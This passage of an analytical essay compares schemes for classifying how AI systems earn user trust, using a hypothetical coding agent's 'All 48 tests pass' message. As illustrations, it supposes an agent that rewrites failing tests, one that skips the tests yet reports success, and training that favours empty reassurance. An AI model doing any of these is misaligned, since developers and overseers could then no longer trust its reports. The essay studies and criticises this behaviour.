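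By their definition, trust is *warranted* if changing the system's ability to keep the contract would change the trust. One of their examples is a user who trusts a model because its interface is attractive. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since both need a large budget, but making this model worse wouldn't affect her trust. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails.

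Warranted trust has two possible sources. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding how the system reasons and finding that it reasons as it should. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the system's behaviour, and is trust in whoever or whatever evaluated it. The developer's trust is extrinsic, so it can be no better than the tests. Jacovi and colleagues say an evaluation needs correct and representative data, conditions that haven't changed much since, and a measure that a system can satisfy only by keeping the contract. The 48 tests don't meet the last requirement, because a system can pass them without keeping the contract.

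Their definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure trust, secretly make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. Suppose developers accept every change that comes with the message, and researchers replace an agent whose fixes are right 80% of the time with one whose fixes are right 40% of the time. Assume again that the tests catch three quarters of the wrong fixes, and that each agent gets one attempt. The message then comes with 85% of the first agent's changes and 55% of the second's, so acceptance falls, which shows that the trust is at least partly warranted. If both agents instead rewrite any test that fails, the message comes with every change and acceptance stays at 100%, which shows that the trust is unwarranted.

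Trust can meet this criterion and still be too high. With honest tests, about 6% of the changes developers accept from the first agent are wrong, compared with 27% of those from the second. Developers respond to the drop in quality only because they see fewer messages, and they still accept every change that has one. Jacovi and colleagues note that others call warranted trust "calibrated", but the developers' trust in this example is warranted and not calibrated.

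### Reassuring behaviour that nobody chose

Unlike the division into explicit and implicit assurances, these classifications do not depend on the designer's intent. The developer can't tell from the agent's message whether anybody meant it to reassure her, and the agent's makers may not know either. Suppose no engineer told the agent to finish with a test report, but people who rated its answers during training preferred those that ended with one. Training would then make such endings more common, even though nobody had considered them.

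This habit is by definition an implicit assurance, but unlike rust on the escort vehicle, which affects trust by accident, it was favoured in training because of its effect on people. Training could favour an empty reassurance in the same way, since a rater in a hurry is unlikely to rerun the tests.

In the scheme's defence, it is meant for designers, who need to separate the effects they planned from those they still have to look for. An assurance can also change class. Israelsen points out that designers can deliberately turn a property that other engineers built for different reasons into an explicit assurance. An agent's habit also becomes an explicit assurance once its makers notice it and decide to keep it because it reassures users.

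This reply works for an engineer's own planning, but less well for a regulator who wants to hold a company responsible, because a company that never studies a profitable behaviour in its system can truthfully call it implicit. A third category would deal with this by covering behaviour that training selected because people responded well to it. Developers could often identify such behaviour by comparing a model before and after training on human ratings.

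### One message, several audiences

A signal may also be explicit for one user and implicit for another. The makers wrote "All 48 tests pass" for developers. If a manager reads the line in a release record as permission to launch, it is an implicit signal to the manager, whose trust the makers did not intend to affect.

Liao and Sundar assess each cue separately for each group of users. They imagine an app called HealthChecker, which suggests diagnoses and shows the symptoms that most influenced each one. A doctor can judge whether those symptoms support the diagnosis, but a patient may simply assume that an app able to explain itself must be competent. Liao and Sundar therefore expect the explanation to give doctors an accurate impression but to risk making patients trust the app too much. They inferred this from earlier studies and did not test it on users of such an app.

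A defender of the assurance scheme can reply that its definition concerns *a user's* trust, so designers can classify a message separately for each audience. Israelsen and Ahmed themselves cite work by Lacher and colleagues on how engineers, operators and passengers differ in their trust of the same transport system. The reply succeeds, though it requires some extra work. Designers need to repeat only the entries that depend on people. The message's level of integration stays the same for every audience, because deleting the message would have the same effect on the code whoever reads it.

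### Assurances without an algorithm

User assessment fits awkwardly in a survey of *algorithmic* assurances because the agent does little or no processing. Israelsen and Ahmed summarise one version of it as "making stuff that (obviously) doesn't break improves trust". That is good advice for engineering in general, but it isn't a technique for producing assurances.

The class makes more sense as one end of a continuous scale. Many engineers print a raw result and let users work out what it means, which is tempting because they can add the printout at any stage. If a survey left this option out, readers would not see that it is a choice or that it rests on strong assumptions. Someone also has to decide which result to print. Printing either the number of passed tests or a list of untested functions might take a few lines of code, but only the list would have helped the developer.

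That defence covers displays but not performance that users observe for themselves, such as a month in which the billing program makes no mistakes, because the designer has added nothing for them to read. Classing observed performance as an implicit assurance, as Israelsen did in 2017, would be more consistent.

### Honest and false reports

Suppose that on another day the agent skips the tests but still reports, "All 48 tests pass." The false message has the same intent, level of integration, target and form as the honest one. A classification that can't separate the two seems to miss what the developer most needs to know, which is whether the report is true.

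It is reasonable for the scheme not to classify assurances by truth. Something counts as an assurance if it affects trust, whether or not it is true. The scheme also classifies kinds of report, whereas truth is a property of a single report, and the same line of text can be true one day and false the next. Truth would not have been enough anyway, since the original message was true and still misled the developer.

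The rival schemes don't fully solve the problem either. Liao and Sundar require a good cue to be truthful, meaning that the system's creator uses it without intending to deceive. An honest company would meet that condition even if its agent skipped the tests. The relevance condition of Schlicker and colleagues and the experiment of Jacovi and colleagues could reveal, over many cases, that the message doesn't depend on the quality of the code, but neither would identify which messages were false.

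Designers could, however, classify reports by how hard they are to fake. Liao and Sundar come close to this when they recommend "expensive" cues, such as outside certification, comprehensive documentation and a record of good audits. They take the idea from evolutionary theories of signalling, in which a signal is reliable if an animal of poor quality can't sustain it. But expensive cues protect users only when deception costs more than honesty. Polished documentation costs about as much for a bad product as for a good one, and Liao and Sundar acknowledge that high costs could also push out smaller companies. An agent can write "All 48 tests pass" as easily when it is false as when it is true. Faking a result on a test server that the agent has no permission to change would be much harder, and running that server might cost the company very little.

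### Choosing a classification

None of the four other classifications could replace the assurance scheme for an engineer planning a new agent, because only level of integration shows which assurances she has to build in from the start. The other classifications are usually better for someone who starts with a finished product or a confused user.

| Task | Most useful classification |
|---|---|
| Decide when in development to build an assurance | Level of integration |
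| Separate planned effects on trust from side effects | Explicit and implicit assurances |
| Decide what a display should contain | Chen and colleagues' three levels |
| List everything in a product that may affect trust | Liao and Sundar's three kinds of cue |
| Find out why users ignored or misread a report | Schlicker and colleagues' four conditions |
| Test whether users' trust would fall if the agent got worse | Jacovi and colleagues' warranted and unwarranted trust |

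A designer can also combine them. For the billing program, the agent might report: "All 48 tests pass on the company's test server. I did not change any tests. None of them covers a payment that times out, so the program may still charge a customer twice." The developer can check the first two sentences against the server's log and the project's history. The third adds the missing forecast and identifies the contract that the tests don't cover. Reading it will probably lower her trust in the fix, and she will know to write a test for payment timeouts before she releases the program.
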